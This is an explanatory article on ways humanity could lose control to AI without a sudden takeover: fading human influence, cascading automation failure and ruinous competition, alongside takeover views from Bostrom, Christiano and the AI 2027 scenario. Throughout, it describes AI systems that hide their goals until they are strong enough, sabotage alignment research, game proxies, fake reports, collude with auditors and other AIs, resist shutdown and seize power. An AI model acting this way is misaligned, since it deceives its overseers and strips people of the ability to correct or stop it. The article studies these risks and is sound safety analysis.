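# Losing control to AI without a decisive takeover: fading human influence, cascading automation failure and ruinous competition

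## What losing control means, and how it differs from a takeover

Loss of control to AI is a state in which people can no longer steer, correct or stop AI systems or the institutions those systems run. In the best-known account of how this could happen, a single powerful, malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe" in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably not look like that, and described two other scenarios. In one, people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, until human intentions hardly count ("going out with a whimper"). In the other, systems that tend to expand their own power spread through the economy, and many of them fail together during a crisis ("going out with a bang").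 Both scenarios assume that AI is deployed fairly broadly and that researchers never learn to build systems that try to do what people intend. Christiano granted that with fast enough progress, events would look more like the stereotype.

In a *takeover*, one AI system, or several acting together, seizes decisive power. A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough power for one actor to dominate the world against all opposition. A state that could disarm every other state in an afternoon would have this advantage. The United States did not have it from 1945 to 1949, even though it was the only nuclear power. A world is *unipolar* if one power dominates it, as would be the case if a single company's AI ran every army and every large firm. Today's world, with its rival states and rival AI companies, is *multipolar*.

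*Alignment* is the extent to which a system does what the people it serves want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, describes a small failure of alignment. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Institutions can also be poorly aligned. If a police force's budget depends on lowering reported crime, and it does this by discouraging people from reporting crimes, it is poorly aligned with the public. In this case, reported crime is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure.

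An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Examples would be an asteroid strike that killed everyone or a worldwide tyranny that could never fall.

### What there is to lose

Most writing on loss of control does not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausible goals, meaning goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. On this view, control is mainly about getting what one wants and only secondarily about power over other things. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, for example, still goes hungry. People in control must be able to choose their goals and change them later. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever obstacles arise, which the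 paper calls "requisite variety". Finally, the parts of the system they rely on must work toward roughly the same ends.

Control comes in levels, and it is always control by a particular person or group. A ministry may lose control of how software sorts benefit claims and still decide who deserves benefits. A company's directors may keep control while its customers lose it. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption alone may stop them from getting what they want.

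A drawback of so broad a definition is that it makes loss of control old and common, as Chin and colleagues accept. They also cite a sceptical view that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. That seems too strong if control is a matter of degree. Nobody fully controls civilisation, but governments had enough control to remove lead from petrol.

Official definitions are narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls a general-purpose AI system any longer, and people could get control back only at extreme cost or not at all. The 2025 edition's wording, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), was "no clear path to regaining control", so the newer version more clearly covers disasters that people could reverse only by accepting severe losses. The European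 Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a still lower threshold, requiring only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions like these and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether the AI must be superintelligent or only sufficiently capable, and on whether the loss is irreversible. They propose a scale that combines severity with persistence. It runs from "deviation", which is easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which can be contained at great cost, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as extinction.

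Both works set aside much of what Christiano feared. A footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its discussion to *active* loss of control and excludes the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI so widely that they gradually lose control. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, includes it. He separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones, which arise from the way systems and institutions fit together. The accidental class covers both gradual dependence and automated systems that interact too fast for anyone to supervise. For all accidental incidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading in a falling stock market. These suit a runaway cascade but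 suit gradual dependence rather badly, because people who have lost the skill to run things themselves gain little from a reset.

### When the loss is existential

People can lose control of something and still be far from losing the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three end states that would be bad enough to count as losing the future: all humans die; humans survive, but civilisation permanently loses the capacity to recover; or humanity lives on, perhaps in comfort, with no meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and no realistic way to regain it.

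That last outcome, permanent disempowerment, happens in steps. People transfer important authority to AI systems, their own agency erodes, and then they lose the means of restoring it. None of these steps requires a malicious AI. Sienicki and Sienicki say that each step needs its own argument. Evidence that people delegate a great deal to AI supports only the first step, because those people may still have the right to decide, available replacements, and institutions that can undo the arrangement.

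Losing control to AI is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent and destroys most of what humanity could have become. A country depends on AI if AI systems run its power grid and its engineers have forgotten how to run it by hand. If the systems then fail and the engineers need a whole winter to restore supply, the country has temporarily lost control and many people have probably died, but this is not an existential catastrophe. Nor is every permanent loss, since people could give up setting traffic lights forever and lose nothing that matters. An existential loss of control need not kill anyone. Gruetzemacher expects that a permanent loss of control would often lock in a dystopia, or the complete marginalisation of humanity, indefinitely. It is disputed whether permanently losing control to systems that treated people well would also count.

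### Three paths without a takeover

Human influence can fade as people hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each handover sensible on its own, until human choices no longer affect the economy, the culture or the state. This is usually called *gradual disempowerment*. No system has to disobey for it to happen, and people do get richer for a while. Christiano expected educated people to disagree sincerely about whether anything had gone wrong, because the early stages resemble corporate lobbying and other ordinary ways institutions drift from the public interest.

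Many automated systems can also break down at once, in a *correlated automation failure*, because their failures share a cause or because one failure sets off the next. Power cuts and market crashes already spread this way, and people recover from them. In Christiano's version people cannot recover, partly because they depend on the machines, and partly because some of the systems still running are *influence-seeking*, meaning that their behaviour tends to preserve and expand their own power, whatever their other goals.

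Competition can be ruinous even if every AI system obeys its owner. In a *multipolar trap*, sometimes nicknamed Moloch, each party must sacrifice something it values to keep up, and all end up worse off. For example, a firm that keeps human review of its decisions loses business to one that drops it, and a state that slows its military automation falls behind a neighbour that does not. If such pressure permanently destroys most of what makes the future worth having, the result is *value erosion*. The phrase "losing control of AI" fits this slightly oddly, since people may give every order themselves and still be unable to control the overall outcome.

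| | Takeover | Fading influence | Cascading failure | Ruinous competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One AI system, or several in concert | Firms, states and citizens who delegate | Many automated systems without a common plan | Rival firms and states, and their AI systems |
| How fast | Days to years | Years to decades | Slow build-up, sudden collapse | Years to generations |
| Must any AI intend it? | Yes | No | Not the breakdown itself, though influence-seeking makes recovery harder | No |
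| When irreversible | Once opposition can no longer succeed | At no clear moment | Once society could not recover from a large failure, perhaps well before one happens | Once nobody can enforce a truce |
| Warning | Possibly none, since concealment helps the attempt | Plenty, but ambiguous | Smaller failures, unless quick repairs keep them too small to alarm anyone | Visible throughout, but no party can safely act on it alone |

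Real events could fit more than one of these categories. One early commenter on *What failure looks like* complained that its phrasing lets readers imagine a future without robot armies. The commenter argued that AI systems pursuing bad proxies or seeking influence would by then be running the armies, and could dispossess humanity by force. Christiano's text includes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. Some writers therefore use "takeover" for any future in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions, a definition that includes fading human influence.

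Three variables distinguish the main stories of takeover in this wide sense: whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or climb over years, whether one system or many end up with power, and how the systems' goals go wrong. Goals can go wrong because the training objective rewards the wrong thing, a failure of *outer* alignment, or because the system learns some other goal from a sound objective, a failure of *inner* alignment. The classic story has a sudden jump and a single winner, with either kind of misalignment. Christiano's "whimper" scenario is slow, leaves many systems with power, and results from badly chosen objectives. His "bang" scenario is also slow and involves many systems, but they have learned goals that nobody gave them. Other combinations are possible. For example, a slow start can still end with a single winner if one system buys more computing hardware than its rivals, improves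 itself faster and eventually dominates them all.

A slow loss of control is plausible only if there is a reason why firms and governments would go on deploying AI systems for years despite faults they can see. The usual explanation is strong competitive pressure. No such reason is needed if a system becomes unstoppable soon after its release, because people have little time to react. But a slow loss of control can happen with less capable systems, because people give them power and they don't have to seize it. Ruinous competition fits this pattern least well, because its AI systems may all be aligned with their owners.

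### How likely experts have thought each path

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the results of a questionnaire sent in August 2020 to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents assumed that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe and gave probabilities for five scenarios and a remainder, so their answers don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. On average they gave about 16% to a takeover by a single superintelligence, 16% to Christiano's bang, 18% to the whimper, 26% to war and misuse together, and 25% to other causes. The figure for war and misuse may be too low, because the published summary puts the average for each of the five named scenarios between 15% and 18%, which would make those two together at least 30%.

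Respondents disagreed a great deal, even though their average estimates were similar across scenarios. Clarke and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less, while at least one respondent gave each scenario 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, though perhaps only because other disasters now seemed more likely to happen first.

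The questions had problems too. Clarke and colleagues' definition of an AI catastrophe included any case in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A commenter objected that this groups using too much AI with using too little. They described the whimper only as permanently losing "some influence over the future", a weaker loss than in the other stories, and gave competition no option of its own. The answers also predate ChatGPT by two years and are best read as a record of what one small field thought in 2020.

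No later survey seems to have asked experts the same question. The largest relevant one, from 2023, asked AI researchers for the overall probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Kauk then asked 241 language models that question, along with the most likely cause. The models chose rogue AI in 88% of answers and an AI race in 10%. These answers are no substitute for an expert survey, since the models probably echo their training data, including published polls. Fading influence was also split between the two categories, because "rogue AI" covered systems that game a proxy and "AI race" covered growing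 dependence on AI.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing the paths. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years in three anonymous rounds, and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. Competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6% for competitive dynamics and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power but not competitive dynamics, so the panel apparently thought competitive dynamics easier to mitigate. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far short of existential,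 and five years is too short to capture much of a loss of influence that happens over decades.

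## The view that an AI system or alliance seizes power

Most of the experts surveyed in 2020 thought a takeover by a single superintelligence was less likely than they once had, but the idea still has able defenders. They think that a sufficiently capable AI system with the wrong goals would seize power if it could. Many of them also think that the slower ways of losing control would mostly end with AI seizing power.

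### Why a capable system would want power and hide it

The argument took its standard form in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, starts from the idea that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. But very different goals call for similar means. Whether a system's goal is to cure cancer or to make paperclips, it will get further if nobody switches it off or rewrites its goal, and if it has more computers, money and raw materials. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. People who might switch the system off, or who want the raw materials for themselves, would then be in its way whatever its goal, even if it hated no one.

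A weak system that tried to grab power would fail, and its makers would retrain or delete it. If it understands this, it does better to cooperate until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*, and he thought people using ordinary good sense would fail to foresee it. In his story, driverless cars crash less as their software improves and military robots hit fewer bystanders, so engineers infer that smarter AI is safer AI. They test a new general-purpose system in a sealed environment, find that it behaves better with every upgrade, and release it, even though a hostile system waiting for its chance would have passed the same tests as a well-meaning one.

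An AI system need not be deceptive from the start. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it earns money and has a delightful personality. Once it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, it has something to hide.

The argument still depends on the system being able to win. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might be able to do so just because it was first. Once a system can do AI research, it can improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. If this takes weeks or months, rivals who began slightly behind end up far behind. The system then acts once, "without warning or provocation", since a warning would only help its opponents. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concludes only that existential catastrophe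 is a "plausible default outcome" of such an intelligence explosion.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but nobody chooses the goals it ends up with or can read them from those numbers afterwards. Training on long, difficult tasks also favours systems that pursue goals stubbornly, because persistence helps them finish. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect capable systems to have strong goals that match human wishes only by luck, and they want a treaty to ban the race to superintelligence.

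Bostrom has become more willing to accept the risks of building superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something and superintelligence might save them. On those terms, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes his answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". His new position does not affect his 2014 argument about how a takeover would happen. The paper also considers only people who already exist, and sets aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

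### A takeover worked out in detail

The most detailed recent version of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario with two endings. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In early 2026 OpenBrain's AI makes the company's algorithmic research 50% faster, and by January 2027 a newer model triples the pace.

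Eli Lifland described the rest of the story in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). China steals one of OpenBrain's models, leaving the company only a few months ahead. Then signs appear that its newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment research. A committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down, and in the ending the authors thought more likely, it decides to keep racing.

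Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain, where it has some of the best computers in the world and the trust of people who soon let it make their strategic decisions. If it escaped, it would have few chips and might get caught. It secretly builds its successor to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. "AI 2027" puts the point of no return in late 2027, but nothing terrible happens for two more years. Robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China make peace by agreeing to run a jointly designed AI on special chips, without knowing that both countries' systems are misaligned. In 2030, once the machines can manage without people, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. Someone living through 2028 in this scenario would probably describe what was happening as gradual disempowerment.

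How fast the story unfolds depends on whether AI research can speed itself up faster than new ideas become harder to find. Lifland described his team's current model of this. If the supply of chips is fixed, each tenfold gain in software efficiency makes research 10^M times as productive, and the next tenfold gain takes 10^β times as much accumulated research. Progress keeps accelerating if M is greater than β. With M = 3 and β = 2, for instance, the next gain takes a hundred times as much work, but the work goes a thousand times as fast, so the gain arrives in a tenth of the time. With M = 1 and the same β, it takes ten times as long, and progress slows down. The real values are uncertain. The team estimates M partly by asking people how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones at choosing experiments, and it fits β to the historical record.

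The alignment part of the story has no such model behind it. Lifland said that the system turns out misaligned probably because that was the team's median view at the start, and that he is confused about how likely alignment is to go well. He partly accepts the objection that if people cannot align a superintelligence, Agent-4 might also fail to align its successor. But he thinks Agent-4 could put perhaps a thousand times as much high-quality thought into the job, and might only have to pass on goals it already has.

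The authors have since revised other parts. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, though their medians were somewhat later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from their organisation, AI Futures Project, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland now thinks a close race between several companies is more likely than one clear leader, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts with two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain.

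Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. But people who survived only because an AI tolerated them would still have lost control for good.

### Can slow progress still produce a winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that one company could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improves gradually and many companies share in the progress, although one might expect those companies to keep each other in check. He restated the argument and took back an important part of it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021).

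He thinks that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. In a dogfight between planes built thirty years apart, for example, the newer ones would win until they ran out of ammunition. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, the lead needed for conquest would shrink to three years at ten times the old pace, one year at thirty times, and under four months at a hundred times. Technology companies today often have leads of that size.

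Kokotajlo misjudged how easily anyone could keep such a lead because he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so they need a year to catch up. If the rivals speed up tenfold and the company still has 100 secrets, they catch up in about five weeks. They make as much progress in those five weeks as they used to make in a year, so the company has gained nothing from the acceleration. To stay a year ahead, it now needs 1,000 secrets.

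A leader also speeds up. Kokotajlo compares the situation to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, which represents public research, the gap in seconds shrinks. If 90% of a leading company's new ideas come from discoveries that anyone can use, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century. Kokotajlo concludes that this is a strong reason to doubt that anyone would gain a decisive advantage where progress is widely distributed.

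A slow takeoff doesn't rule out a seizure of power. Leaks and spying depend on people and may not speed up as much as research, so secrets could last longer relative to the pace of discovery. Kokotajlo thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still win. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that a two-month lead is very large during a fast takeoff, and that the leader might buy chips from its rivals because chips are worth more to whoever has the best software.

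Christiano agrees that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubts that a company could, because companies need things from the rest of the economy and earn less by hoarding their inventions than by selling them. Kokotajlo replies that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company, probably already controlled by its own AI, capturing the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. That would make the trust of officials more important and the size of the economy outside the company much less so.

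### An alliance of systems

A takeover could involve many AI systems rather than one that beats all the others. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano describes a world in which AI systems run factories, data centres and investment firms, and do most of the work of monitoring other AI systems. He thinks they would probably succeed if they all wanted to disempower humanity. He believes that even in good futures the systems could take over, but wouldn't want to.

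In such a world, a system that rebelled alone would fail because other systems would stop or report it, and this protects people. Christiano compares the situation to an ordinary coup, which each conspirator joins only if enough others will. Rebellion is a losing strategy for every system while people seem to be in charge, but a war or other shock can weaken human control until rebellion becomes a winning strategy for many systems at once. He puts the probability of outcomes of this general kind at "tens of percent" and calls his conclusions somewhat speculative.

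If the danger is real, he expects researchers to see fairly compelling examples in the laboratory first. But companies could easily learn the wrong lesson from them. If an AI system cripples the server it runs on and its owners train it not to do so again, it may learn to behave, or it may learn that small rebellions get punished and only a very big one is worth trying.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted in the comments on *What failure looks like* that such an alliance would form. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police one another. He also pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, and the world might never recover, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, answered that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders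 seized power for themselves without coordinating especially closely. He thought the leaders of rich democracies refrain mainly because a coup would not get them anything they want. Ngo replied that coordination looks difficult if each AI system has about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each has as much as a country.

### Do the slower paths end in a takeover?

People who hold this view can accept that human influence will fade slowly and still see the fading as the start of a takeover. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, complained in an early comment that Christiano's stories seemed to have no robot armies. By that point, he wrote, every effective army would be robotic, and people could not overcome such a force even if they united. As an example of how readers had been misled, he cited a Vox article that described the first story as human irrelevance and took "influence-seeking"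 in the second to mean that machines become good at persuading people.

Christiano mostly agreed about the second story, the "bang". By influence he meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example. But he expected people to lose before robots could defeat a united humanity, because AI would have easier ways to win than a clean war. He worried that stressing this would make unity and stability look like a solution, when they would only buy time. He also thought stressing robot armies could mislead, since people would be in trouble with or without a literal army. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought a takeover might not need an army, since AI systems could manipulate people into giving up control and leave most of the violence to humans fighting humans.

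Christiano agreed less about the "whimper". He thinks developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people, for example by training them to take actions whose results look acceptable on video. The videos will still look fine when things have gone badly wrong, and the real problem will be too complicated for people to see. He agrees that a robot takeover is likely to follow, perhaps about a year later, and he conceded that the first story was misleading on this point. He had focused on the earlier period because it contains the last chances to prevent the disaster.

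Shulman also thought that halfway conditions would not last. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. One commenter objected that fairly well-aligned systems would help with alignment only if people could check their work, and that if they could, supervising AI would be relatively easy anyway. Shulman could imagine an exception in which AI systems seize the United States and China, Japan's AI and robot army stay under human control, and the AI-controlled and human-controlled states both survive.

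Wei Dai described how economic competition could lead to an AI takeover. Large human organisations struggle to get many people to work toward the same end. AI-run firms might avoid this problem, because two AI systems could merge their goals and become copies of each other. In his scenario, some countries would forbid such mergers for safety or ideological reasons. Others would allow them in order to compete, until a single AI controlled a whole national economy, gained a decisive advantage and turned against humanity. This would require a long series of profitable mergers but no sudden leap in capability.

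Christiano called the merging of firms a "risk factor" that would make his scenarios worse without changing their outline. He had left out such factors, including war and very fast progress, so that readers could judge whether there was a danger even under something like business as usual. Dai replied that easy merging looked like a separate problem from building systems that try to do what people intend. He seems right, since even well-aligned firms would have a reason to merge, although the final betrayal requires a misaligned AI.

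How much the slower paths matter on their own depends heavily on the speed of AI progress, because faster progress makes it less likely that AI will be in wide use before things go wrong. Paul Christiano wrote in *What failure looks like* that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations "start to look more like the caricature", with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory rather than across the world. Agent-4's quiet capture of OpenBrain is close to what he describes.

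Kokotajlo has moved somewhat closer to Christiano's view. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he now considered a version of the "bang" the most plausible route to doom, and that he had begun to think more about points of no return than about decisive advantage. He suggested that "correlated automation failure" is a euphemism for a coup, in which powerful AI systems decide that the time has come to join together and overturn the old order.

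## The view that human influence fades step by step

There are two main accounts of how human influence could fade without AI systems planning it. Paul Christiano's account, known as "you get what you measure", is that AI will be much better at hitting measurable targets than at achieving what people meant by them. The newer account, *gradual disempowerment*, is that economies and governments treat people fairly well largely because they need people, and that AI will remove that need. Better measurement would help with Christiano's problem but would do little about gradual disempowerment, since a government could know exactly what its citizens want and still have no reason to provide it.

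### You get what you measure

*What failure looks like* starts from the limits of trial and error. Christiano imagines a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep whichever works, or build a model of Bob and search for the message most likely to persuade him. Neither method helps Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. To help him, an adviser has to understand what makes advice good. Similarly, people's reported life satisfaction can rise without their lives improving, and their wealth on paper can grow without giving them more control over resources.

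People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. AI widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies, which only helps when the results can be scored. Human reasoning about what sort of future to build does not speed up in the same way, so it has less and less effect on what happens.

One of Christiano's examples is law enforcement. To fill in the details, suppose a city tells its police to reduce complaints and make residents feel safer, and buys an AI system to help. At first the system tests patrol routes and street lighting. Burglaries fall, and residents have good reason to feel safer. Once these easy gains run out, changing the figures becomes easier than preventing more crime. A longer complaint form reduces complaints, and so does a polite reply that convinces victims nothing can be done. Nobody has to order these changes, because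 the system keeps whatever brings the numbers down.

The city notices that hospitals are treating as many stab wounds as ever, although reported assaults have halved. It adds hospital records to the target and bans the longer form. Christiano expects repairs like these to work for a while. But each repair adds another figure that the system can influence, and after enough of them nobody on the council can follow how patrols, insurance payments and messages to residents affect one another. So the council buys a second AI system to look for flaws in the measures. It has to judge this system by a proxy too, perhaps the number of police scandals that break in the following year, and a system that keeps scandals out of the news will score as well as one that prevents them.

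In the final stage, the police hide their failures and coerce people who complain, while most residents feel safe. A mayor who tries to change this meets resistance from many AI systems at once, because reform would hurt the police's figures, the mayor's own approval rating and local house prices, and a different system is working to improve each of these. The systems can resist reform without a plan to keep power, since each only has to protect its own score.

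Christiano expects many ordinary people to sense that something has gone wrong and to demand reform without a clear idea of what to change. He thinks some countries may stop expanding their use of AI, but that they will then fall behind economically and militarily. The countries that carry on will look successful, partly because their systems optimise for looking prosperous. Wealth does not help much either, because investors who try to change the world with their profits end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

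If a police system aimed for safety and used complaints only as evidence of it, it would have no reason to make the complaint form longer. But Christiano assumes that nobody has learned to build such a system.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a society that is much better at fixing the measures it uses to judge AI systems. These systems run factories, investment funds and armies, and people judge them by results because they cannot follow the reasoning. In some early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city because they can fake the reports from it. People respond with later audits, satellites and hundreds of extra cameras, and these work. Eventually, machines build and maintain the sensors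 as well, and people have to ask another machine whether a factory makes widgets or weapons.

The monitoring finally fails without any report showing it. AI systems seize the sensors and data centres, feed themselves good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. So this version does end in force, although the systems only aimed to make everything look fine. Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and he placed the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He guessed that going from a "kind of weird" world to runaway technological change would take 3 to 30 years, and set the story near the fast end.

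### Institutions that no longer need people

The case for gradual disempowerment does not depend on badly chosen targets. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper for a major machine-learning conference. A summary in 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a briefing by an organisation that gives career advice, divides their argument into six claims:

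1. Economies, governments and other large social systems now serve human interests, at least roughly.
2. Several things keep them doing so, including votes, consumer demand and their reliance on human work and thought.
3. As they come to rely more on advanced AI and less on people, they will serve people less well.
4. AI may win important roles partly because it follows its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, and this could make the systems serve people even less.
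5. If one system stops serving people, the others become more likely to stop too.
6. People could therefore lose their influence gradually and perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The first claim is more modest than it may sound. Economies and governments also produce wars and pollution, but over the long run the human population has grown, and people now live longer and are richer. That would be surprising if these systems ignored human interests entirely.

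Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this. *Explicit* alignment comes from controls that people use deliberately, such as voting and choosing what to buy. *Implicit* alignment arises because institutions can't function without people. A government can ignore a petition from railway workers much more easily than a strike. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can block a president's order, even if they have no legal right to refuse. Nobody designed this protection, so nobody is in charge of maintaining it, and it could disappear without any change in the law.

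David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, bases his argument mainly on implicit alignment. He told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be best for growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks people's deliberate control over their governments is already weak. If he is right, votes may offer less protection than they seem to once people are no longer needed, though how much protection votes and property would give is very much in dispute.

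### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, the change begins with work. Economists often argue that there will always be some wage at which it pays to employ a person. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but says that employing people has costs besides their wages. Firms would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, because children are unreliable. Adults working among much faster machines would be in a similar position, since the machines would have to wait for them and correct their mistakes. He expects that letting a human surgeon operate will come to look irresponsible, so a society could keep people away from anything important even if it were very fond of them.

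Once people cannot earn much, investors have little reason to pay for their education. Wages also fund a smaller share of the economy's spending, so consumer choice has less influence on what gets produced. A factory that sells parts to other automated factories loses no sales if people have no use for what those factories make.

People may lose influence over their work before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. These teams may be more efficient than people working without AI, but their work may express different values from those people's. If customers choose these teams anyway, important work drifts away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

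The argument about culture is less familiar. For most of history, a culture that left its members unable to feed or defend themselves tended to disappear. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, in his telling, believed in no violence and no sex. Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher who criticizes much of the paper, agrees with this argument. He writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint will disappear once AI does the work. A country could then adopt an ideology that was terrible for its people without producing any less.

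AI systems would also make much of the culture and pass ideas to one another without a person in between. People already fight over how ChatGPT frames controversial topics, as they once fought over Wikipedia, because its framing can become the default. Duvenaud compares the result to clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it, and the people who make it know what they are doing, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving every video-maker a loyal AI assistant would not change what people watch.

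Davidson is less worried about this than about misaligned AI, because human customers would still decide what sells. He thinks that if people have most of the money, they will tend to copy others whose media habits help them flourish. This argument assumes that people keep their economic power, and it is weaker if AI-made culture also shapes what they want to buy.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and AI could replace them in all three roles. Duvenaud adds that citizens without jobs might become a nuisance to their governments. If everyone lives on a universal basic income, the main way to get richer is to campaign for a bigger payment for one's own group, and people will have plenty of time to do so. A government that gave in to every campaign would be unstable, and one that quietly reduced its citizens' say would have an advantage over its rivals.

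Something similar could happen inside government offices. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes AI systems that direct resources to whatever issue is most prominent. Human deliberation then looks like a wasteful delay that officials have reason to remove. They may also remove the means of contesting decisions, which would make the change hard to reverse. This is a hypothesis about institutions that do not exist yet, but it explains how conscientious officials could help reduce human influence.

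Automation would also make it easier to seize power by force. If someone claims on the radio today to be the new president, people can check by calling soldiers they know. They couldn't do that if a few administrators controlled a robot army. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people's influence fades for a while and then a coup, or some other rapid seizure of power, finishes the process. Carl Shulman and others who expect a takeover say something similar about the slower paths. But the paper argues that people could lose control even without a coup.

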